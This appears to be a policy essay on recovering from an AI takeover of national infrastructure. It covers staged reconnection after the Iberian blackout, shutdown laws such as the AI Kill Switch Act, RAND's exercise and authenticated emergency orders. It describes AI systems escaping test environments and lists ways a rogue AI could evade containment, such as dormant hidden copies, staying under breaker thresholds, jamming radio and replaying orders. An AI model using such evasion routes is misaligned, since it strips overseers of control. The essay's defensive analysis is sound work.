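Grid operators are among the few people who have planned and carried out a restart of this kind for a whole country. At 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of technical factors that let the voltage rise too fast.

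Most power stations can't restart without electricity to run their pumps and controls. Operators can either bring it in over a link from a neighbouring country or carry out a black start, in which a station starts on its own batteries or diesel generator. That station then supplies a small area, called an island. Operators add customers a few at a time, because production has to match consumption second by second, and then connect the island to others.

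Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it energised its first substation at 12:43, ten minutes after the blackout began. This was Hernani, near the French border, which it supplied with power from France. Elsewhere it used black starts, and had formed eight electrical islands by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. By about 17:00 parts of ten regions had power, and parts of Madrid and Valencia followed around an hour later. Every substation on the high-voltage network was live by 04:00 the next morning, and by 07:00 Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of demand.

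Portugal's grid operator, REN, had to begin with two power stations. REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) describes a "very gradual process" of reconnecting the areas around them, then the areas next to those, with priority for hospitals, security forces and transport. Lusa (2025) reported that some starts failed and operators had to rebuild islands. At 18:36 Portugal began receiving power from Spain again, which sped up the restoration. By 23:00 Spanish time (22:00 in Portugal), 85 of Portugal's 89 substations were live, according to REN's *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025). The rest followed shortly before 00:30.

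Restoring the high-voltage networks after the Iberian blackout took about 12 hours in Portugal and 15 and a half in Spain. pv Europe reports that the official investigators credited thorough restoration procedures, among other things. The dependence of power and communications on each other still caused trouble. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists communication problems between local network operators and large users, as well as black-start units that failed to start. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that one of the investigation's leaders recommended testing black starts more and ensuring that telecommunications keep working for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage.

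Twenty-four hours would have been enough in Spain but would probably be far too short after an AI takeover. The Iberian operators could trust their instruments, and neighbours with working grids could help at once. If an AI system had been in the control computers, engineers would have had to check each island's equipment before connecting it, and some might have had to operate breakers by hand for days. Resetting industrial controllers would require specialist engineers at every site, and they would need a way to talk to one another throughout.

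#### An order for digital services

The same approach suggests an order for restarting a country's digital infrastructure:

1. Power stations and substations, under local or manual control, with data centres that could host the AI system still cut off.
2. Voice communication that doesn't depend on the compromised networks, such as radio.
3. A few trusted machines for building and checking software.
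4. Directories and certificate authorities, with new keys and new credentials for the people who run them.
5. The equipment that directs network traffic, and accurate clocks.
6. Update servers and other parts of the control plane.
7. Hospitals, payments, food distribution and other essential services.
8. Everything else.

Hospitals can't wait until step six to treat patients. They and food suppliers would have to work on paper or on isolated computers until their turn came, though a hospital might risk a limited connection sooner. The control plane has to be restored before ordinary computers because a compromised update server would undo the work on all of them.

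### Staged reconnection

Gruetzemacher recommends that systems first restart in a safe mode, running little besides diagnostics until people verify that the threat is gone. He suggests that AI data centres may need a special version. Nobody has designed one in detail, but it would presumably let technicians inspect the disks and firmware while the accelerators stayed locked. Safe mode could be brief after an accidental loss of control, but an adversarial system requires much longer checks, and he wants each containment measure to stay in place until those checks are complete.

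Responders can then divide the network into small zones, watch each one, and connect it to the next only if it seems clean. Suppose there are 20 zones, and each has an independent 5% chance of hiding a copy of the AI system. If responders connect them all on the same day without watching them first, there is a 64% chance that at least one copy gets through. If they watch each zone first and would catch a hidden copy 80% of the time, the chance falls to 18%. If a copy stays inactive while they watch, they might catch it only 10% of the time, and the chance is still 60%.

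Monitoring alone won't stop an AI system that is patient enough to keep a hidden copy inactive. Reconnecting zones in stages also limits the damage from a copy that nobody has detected. If the copy becomes active after two zones have joined, people lose two zones rather than 20, provided they can still separate them. Each link between zones therefore needs a cut-off that staff can operate by hand. The AI system can defeat this too by waiting until the last zone has joined, but each week it waits gives technicians time to reset more machines and fix more flaws.

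The order in which zones are reconnected affects how long reconnection takes. At one zone a week, connecting 20 would take nearly five months. If zones join in pairs, then the pairs join each other, and so on, it takes five weekly rounds, but the later rounds put large parts of the network at risk at once.

Grid operators reconnect in stages even when nobody is working against them. Portugal halted electricity trading with Spain after the blackout and restored it gradually. It allowed daytime imports of up to 1,500 megawatts from 19 May and raised the limit to between 2,000 and 2,500 a week later, Bloomberg's *Portugal Continues Easing Limits on Power Imports From Spain* reported. Portugal was still restricting the connection four weeks after the failure, although engineers had repaired it within a day.

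### How long to wait

The longer services stay offline, the more harm each additional day does. A shop can survive a weekend without card payments more easily than a month. Gruetzemacher thinks that losing digital infrastructure across a region for even a few days could cause severe supply shocks or a complete breakdown of supply chains, and that modern economies have never experienced anything similar.

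One way to decide is to keep waiting as long as

r × L > c

where c is the cost of one more day offline, L is the loss if the AI system retakes the network, and r is how much that day's work lowers the chance of this happening. Take a cost of $35 million a day, the Iranian telecommunications minister's estimate for his country's shutdown, and a loss of $100 billion, which is at the low end of what Amodei feared from a swarm. Another day is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.035 percentage points. If the daily cost doubles every week, it reaches $560 million after four weeks, and a day then has to lower the risk by 0.56 points.

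The numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out deaths, which would matter more than money in a long shutdown. A day of only watching hardly changes r if the AI system is prepared to wait. Under the rule, staying offline is therefore justified only while technicians are using the time to reset machines, replace keys and check software. If they have run out of useful work, they should either reconnect or do something more drastic.

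The rule fails if recapture might be permanent, because L then has no sensible upper limit and almost any reduction in risk would justify another day offline. For such a case, Gruetzemacher describes the last resort of leaving the old equipment disconnected indefinitely and replacing it. He thinks that replacing the network and computing infrastructure would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. The AI system would probably keep quiet, the old equipment would seem to work perfectly, and people would be strongly tempted to switch it back on.

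"Nearly complete" seems too optimistic. New computers ship with firmware from companies the AI system may have reached, and the tools used to compile it would need the checks Wheeler described. People would also want to copy their old data to the new computers. The factories themselves run on the kind of equipment that has to be replaced. At normal rates of production, replacing PCs alone would take about four years.

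A partial replacement is much more realistic. A country could buy new equipment for the machines that everything else relies on, such as directory servers, backbone routers and the computers that control the power grid. It could load this equipment with software built from a trusted start, and let older machines connect only after a full reset. That might mean replacing thousands of machines instead of a billion. Old laptops would remain a risk, but a compromised laptop is far less dangerous when the servers that manage it are new.

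## Who can order these measures and how they would be coordinated

A hospital can decide to reset its laptops or stay offline for another week, but it can't make its suppliers do the same. If the AI system remains on one supplier's computers, it may return through the connection the hospital uses to order medicine. Recovery across a country requires thousands of organisations to act at about the same time, even though some would suffer serious losses, so somebody needs the authority to order them to act and a way to deliver those orders.

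### Who controls what

| Who | What they can do | What they usually need first |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Stop its own copies of the model and lock away the weights | Nothing |
| Cloud provider | Suspend a customer's account and stop its servers | A breach of the customer's contract, or a legal order |
| Internet provider or backbone company | Disconnect a customer or discard traffic | A breach of contract for one customer, and probably a government order for a whole region |
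| Device or software maker | Update, lock or reset devices | The owner's consent, often through the terms of use |
| Power company | Disconnect a building or a district | A safety reason or a government order |
| Government | Order the others to act, or act on people's machines itself | A law that covers the case |

In Europe and the United States, private companies control most of these measures and can take the milder ones without any new law. They may be slow to take harsher ones, because they would bear the cost while others got most of the benefit. An internet provider that cut off a million customers on suspicion would also expect lawsuits. A government order helps with both problems, since it can apply to competitors too and usually gives the company a defence in court.

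### Powers that governments already have

Congress created most of the relevant American powers for other purposes. CISA's emergency directives, like the one on SolarWinds, bind federal civilian agencies but not private companies. The FBI can repair private machines remotely, but only with a judge's warrant. If the President declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can give orders to power companies. That power exists to keep the grid working, so an order to cut off a data centre's electricity might not survive a legal challenge.

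The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers the internet, and an AI system that isn't acting for a country is hard to describe as a party to a war. Other emergency powers don't require a war, but only the President can declare the national emergency that activates them. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) makes this point about the senator's declaration, which activated none of them.

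*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. The release promotes a bill meant to make such workarounds unnecessary, but its account still suggests that the US government can find some way to stop a commercial model if the developer obeys.

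Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This procedure suits an investigation lasting months better than an emergency lasting hours, and recalling a model doesn't stop a stolen copy from running. The Commission also can't cut off a member state's networks or electricity, because national security remains the responsibility of each state. National authorities can give binding instructions to large cloud providers and network operators under the EU's cybersecurity rules, but each of the 27 member states has its own authorities, which would have to coordinate any EU-wide response.

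Britain has broad general emergency powers but no law specifically for stopping an AI model. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications, money, food or energy. The regulations lapse after 30 days. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Communications Act 2003 also lets a minister direct the telecoms regulator to suspend a network operator's right to provide a service.

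British ministers therefore have clearer authority to shut down a telephone network than to stop one company's AI model, even though stopping the model would do far less harm. In an emergency, ministers might choose the more damaging measure for this reason, or have to rely on the developer to stop the model voluntarily.

### Bills in the US Congress

By late November 2026 none of the three main American proposals had become law.

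| Bill | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies must be able to stop their models, and must do so if the government orders it after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST must publish standards for identifying, monitoring and revoking the access of AI agents | Introduced in the House in September 2026 |
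| AI Emergency Button Act | AI developers must build in a way for people to shut a system down in an emergency | Blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the only one of the three whose sponsors have set out a full procedure for government shutdown orders. It would cover a company that runs an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, offers it to outside customers, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An order would work as follows:

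1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. This could be an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
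3. The company complies as soon as practicable. It keeps the model weights and activity records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has finished.
4. Officials check this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

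Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. That would ruin the smallest companies the bill covers, but a company earning $36.5 billion a year from its model would lose only a fifth of each day's revenue.

The bill's biggest limitation is that it works through the company that runs the model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get no direct access to developers' servers. An order would therefore do little to stop a copy of the model on hijacked hardware, whose owner may not be a company the bill covers.

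It is also doubtful that the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which its sponsors cite in support of it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to third parties. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and one of the models was unreleased. A simple amendment could extend the bill to any system that leaves its test environment. Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

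Bill Gates objects to the whole approach. He says that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). But his description of current systems is mostly a reason to act now, because a shutdown order works only while the developer still controls the computers. Monitoring also does little good if nobody can act on what it finds, as OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June showed.

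The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to what Gates wants. Its sponsors want organisations to be able to see unauthorised agents on their own networks (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). That visibility could make scoping much faster, but Common Dreams describes the bill's guidelines as voluntary, so the organisations with the weakest security might ignore them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers report safety incidents (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

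Newer proposals would create more shutdown powers. In November, California's governor published recommendations that include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The next day, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would meet either standard, so officials would have to decide under pressure. The Kill Switch Act's criteria are clearer where they depend on deaths, which can be counted, but deciding whether an AI system has concealed its intentions would still take judgement.

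### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Legal authority doesn't help much if the people who hold it can't tell what is happening. RAND tested this in an exercise it ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the US President's most senior security advisers for two hours (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

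In the first half, a cyberattack took over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now spreading worldwide, taking over factories, and not communicating with anyone.

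The participants had trouble choosing a response because it depended so much on who the attacker was. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If the attackers were terrorists, the participants wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so guessing wrong in the first week could ruin the response a week later.

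They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles

The participants got stuck again when they tried to shut down only some systems. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could switch off only those, or what harm this would do. They had no list of these systems, so they used the government's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Many of the robots might also be imported, so the people able to disable them could work for foreign companies. Some participants wanted shutdown switches physically built into such machines, while others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

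The participants also had to guess the AI's goals because it did not communicate with them. They asked for a better understanding of how a rogue AI might reason so that they could try to communicate with it. This might help, but a plan that depends on negotiating would also give a manipulative system a chance to influence the responders. Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

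The exercise was small, and its designers chose a severe scenario. But it may have made attribution too easy, because participants were told after a week that AI agents were definitely responsible. In July 2026, tracing a much smaller attack took nine days, even though the developer cooperated and there was no sign that the agents were trying to frame another country.

### Preparing before an incident

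*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that governments track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory incident reports. It advises developers to prepare containment measures that work quickly, write down who decides at each stage, and practise regularly.

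Practice matters most for the companies that run the models, because they would have to act first. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that AI companies were building emergency brakes, but researchers didn't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A drill could at least answer simpler questions, such as how long it takes to stop every copy of a model and which customers lose an essential service. An earlier drill might also have found the model that OpenAI's staff overlooked in July.

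### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's three classes of response are useful for deciding who should have authority over what. Gruetzemacher combines them with his distinction between accidental and adversarial incidents:

| Class | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, and points at which a person must approve the next step | More monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
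| 1: significant limits | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network cuts, stopping computing clusters, an international response |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and industry |

Circuit breakers act automatically and are easy to reset. Nuclear reactors have them, and so do power grids, where equipment disconnects itself if the frequency drifts too far. An adversarial AI system could learn a breaker's threshold and stay just below it, or trip the breaker repeatedly until people disabled it.

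Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to authorise each step against an adversary, with more senior approval for more severe measures. He takes the idea from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, but uses it to keep the response proportionate rather than to send the opponent a signal. How severe the response should be depends on how capable the AI system is and how deeply it has spread into infrastructure. A system that resists shutdown but has little capability or reach might need only Class 0 measures. A highly capable system that has just escaped could justify Class 1 measures before it does much damage, while people can still find the computers it runs on.

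He generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm could be catastrophic. He might make an exception if the AI system had left people unable to carry out containment themselves, but even then he thinks the threshold would have to be extreme.

### When a costly measure is worth taking

Officials deciding whether to move up a step have to compare an uncertain benefit with a nearly certain cost. In the simplest version, they should act if

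p × q × D > C

where p is the chance that the threat is real, q is the chance that the measure works, D is the harm it would then prevent, and C is the cost of the measure itself. Rearranging this gives the lowest value of p that justifies acting, C ÷ (q × D). The numbers below are only illustrative, with D set at $100 billion throughout.

| Measure | C | q | Lowest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
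| Suspend one cloud account | $1 million | 10% | 0.01% |
| Stop all AI accelerators in one cloud region for two days | $200 million | 20% | 1% |
| Cut a country's networks for a week, without preparation | $20 billion | 40% | 50% |
| The same cut, with preparation | $5 billion | 40% | 12.5% |
| The same cut, with preparation and a rehearsed plan | $5 billion | 50% | 10% |

Suspending an account is worthwhile on very slight suspicion, even though it probably won't work. An unprepared country, however, should not cut its networks until it thinks the threat is as likely as not to be real. Preparation reduces the harm from cutting networks because hospitals with spare medicine and paper records can keep treating patients, and shops that accept cash can keep selling food. Gruetzemacher's priorities include food supplies, medicines and backup electricity. He argues that such preparation also makes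 containment more credible, because leaders are more likely to approve a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable.

#### False alarms

Most alarms will be false if the real event is rare. Suppose a dangerous escape happens once in ten years, and a warning system detects 99% of escapes but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, which is three or four times a year. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 2.6%. According to the table, that justifies stopping a cloud region for two days, but not cutting off a country's networks, even if the country is well prepared.

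The November outages that some people blamed on a rogue AI would have been a good test of a rule that cuts networks automatically when several systems fail at once. According to Giella, the Director of National Intelligence said an investigation had found no cyberattack. The rule would have caused a national emergency on top of a few unrelated faults.

#### The cost of waiting

Officials can often improve their estimate of p, the probability that the threat is real, by waiting, but q, the chance that cutting the networks succeeds, falls as the AI system spreads. If p is 20% and q is 40% for the prepared country, cutting the networks today has an expected benefit of $8 billion and costs $5 billion, for a net gain of $3 billion. If tomorrow's evidence will settle whether the threat is real, the country can wait and pay for the cut only if it is. The expected net gain from waiting is $5 billion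 if q has dropped to 30% by then, but only $1 billion if it has dropped to 10%. Waiting is the better choice if q will still be above 20%.

The rule gives little guidance if D includes the end of human civilisation, because then even a tiny p seems to justify any measure. A convincing hoax could be enough to justify shutting down the power grid. Gruetzemacher avoids this by requiring very high confidence before a Class 2 measure, but this risks acting too late.

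### Giving orders without the internet

After a network cut, the government has to tell thousands of operators what to do next. Ordinary telephones may not work, since many now depend on the same networks as the internet. High-frequency radio can cross a continent with no equipment in between, and CISA already coordinates a network of high-frequency radio stations for government agencies and companies. Sending messages this way is slow, so operators need the detailed instructions on paper beforehand. The government can then send a short message telling them to start the plan.

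An operator who hears a minister's voice on the radio can't assume that it belongs to the minister, because an AI system could imitate it. One solution is to give each operator a set of sealed envelopes in advance, delivered by hand:

1. Each envelope has one action written on the outside, such as "disconnect international links", and a random code inside.
2. The government broadcasts the action, the time and the code.
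3. Two people at the operator open the envelope together and compare the codes.
4. If the codes match, they confirm the order through a second channel where possible, then act.
5. They destroy the used code and report back.

An eight-digit code gives an impostor one chance in 100 million per guess. But if all operators have the same codes, a thief needs to open only one envelope to get them. Giving every operator different codes would avoid this, though the government would then have to read out thousands.

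A digital signature avoids this problem. Every operator keeps the government's public key on a small device that never goes online, and the government signs each order with a private key kept in a safe. An intruder who steals the public key can't use it to forge orders. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, or 128 characters when written out to be read over the radio. Each order should include a date and a serial number so that operators can tell if an AI system has recorded a genuine order and replayed it later. But the government has to distribute uncompromised devices before the emergency.

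Orders to cancel a measure need as much preparation as orders to start one. In January 2018, an employee in Hawaii sent the public a false warning of an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because nobody had prepared one. A false order to reconnect could be more dangerous than a false order to disconnect because it might release a contained AI system, so it makes sense to require more people to approve reconnection.

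Some operators will receive no orders. Gruetzemacher suggests that there may need to be default orders for when nobody can reach the people in charge. Britain's nuclear submarines carry an extreme example, a handwritten letter from the Prime Minister telling the commander what to do if the government no longer exists. If infrastructure operators had a default such as "disconnect after 24 hours without contact", an AI system could cause the shutdown by jamming the radio, or prevent it by sending convincing false messages. A milder default, such as switching to local manual control and keeping services running, would do less harm if an equipment fault had caused the loss of contact.

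### Preventing abuse of shutdown powers

A government that can disconnect its country from the internet to stop an AI system can also do so to stop a protest, as Egypt did in 2011 and Iran did in 2026. Officials could also use shutdown powers over AI models to punish a company they dislike or favour its competitor.

The Kill Switch Act includes some safeguards, such as a report to Congress after every order and review by a court. But the company has to stop its model before it can contest the order, and the bill gives its customers no right of appeal. Delaying the order until a judge had heard both sides would be worse in an emergency, because the AI system might have spread by then. A reasonable compromise would let the order take effect immediately but require a judge to review it within a few days, with independent experts who can see the secret evidence.

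Automatic expiry, like the 30-day limit in Britain, is another common safeguard against abuse. It conflicts with Gruetzemacher's advice to keep each measure in place until people have verified that the threat is gone, and an AI system could wait for the deadline. The conflict is smaller if Parliament or a court can renew the measure and has to look at fresh evidence each time, though tired legislators might still let a necessary measure lapse.

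### Countries that refuse to take part

Gruetzemacher leaves most international politics aside, but notes that to deal with a globally entrenched AI system, governments would have to either coordinate or violate other countries' sovereignty. A government might refuse to act because it doubts the evidence, suspects a trick to damage its economy, or hopes to gain while its rivals are offline. If ten countries host copies of the AI system and each has an independent 90% chance of cooperating, there is a 35% chance that all ten will cooperate.

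It would be unwise to rely on a plan that needs every country to take part. Participating countries can cut their links to a country that refuses, which gives that country a strong economic reason to reconsider. But traffic can still pass through third countries, and the AI system would keep its computers in the country that refused and could use them to prepare for the links reopening.

Evidence that a sceptical government can check would probably work better than threats. Investigators could share the traces they have found so that that government's experts can search their own networks. Intelligence agencies often resist this because it reveals what they can detect. Participants in RAND's exercise might have met this resistance if they had tried to convince China in a week.

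The channel for such a conversation has to exist beforehand. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear crisis link for serious cyber incidents too, which gave each side a way to ask whether the other was behind an attack. A denial over that link doesn't prove anything, but in a case like RAND's scenario it could delay retaliation long enough to look for another explanation.
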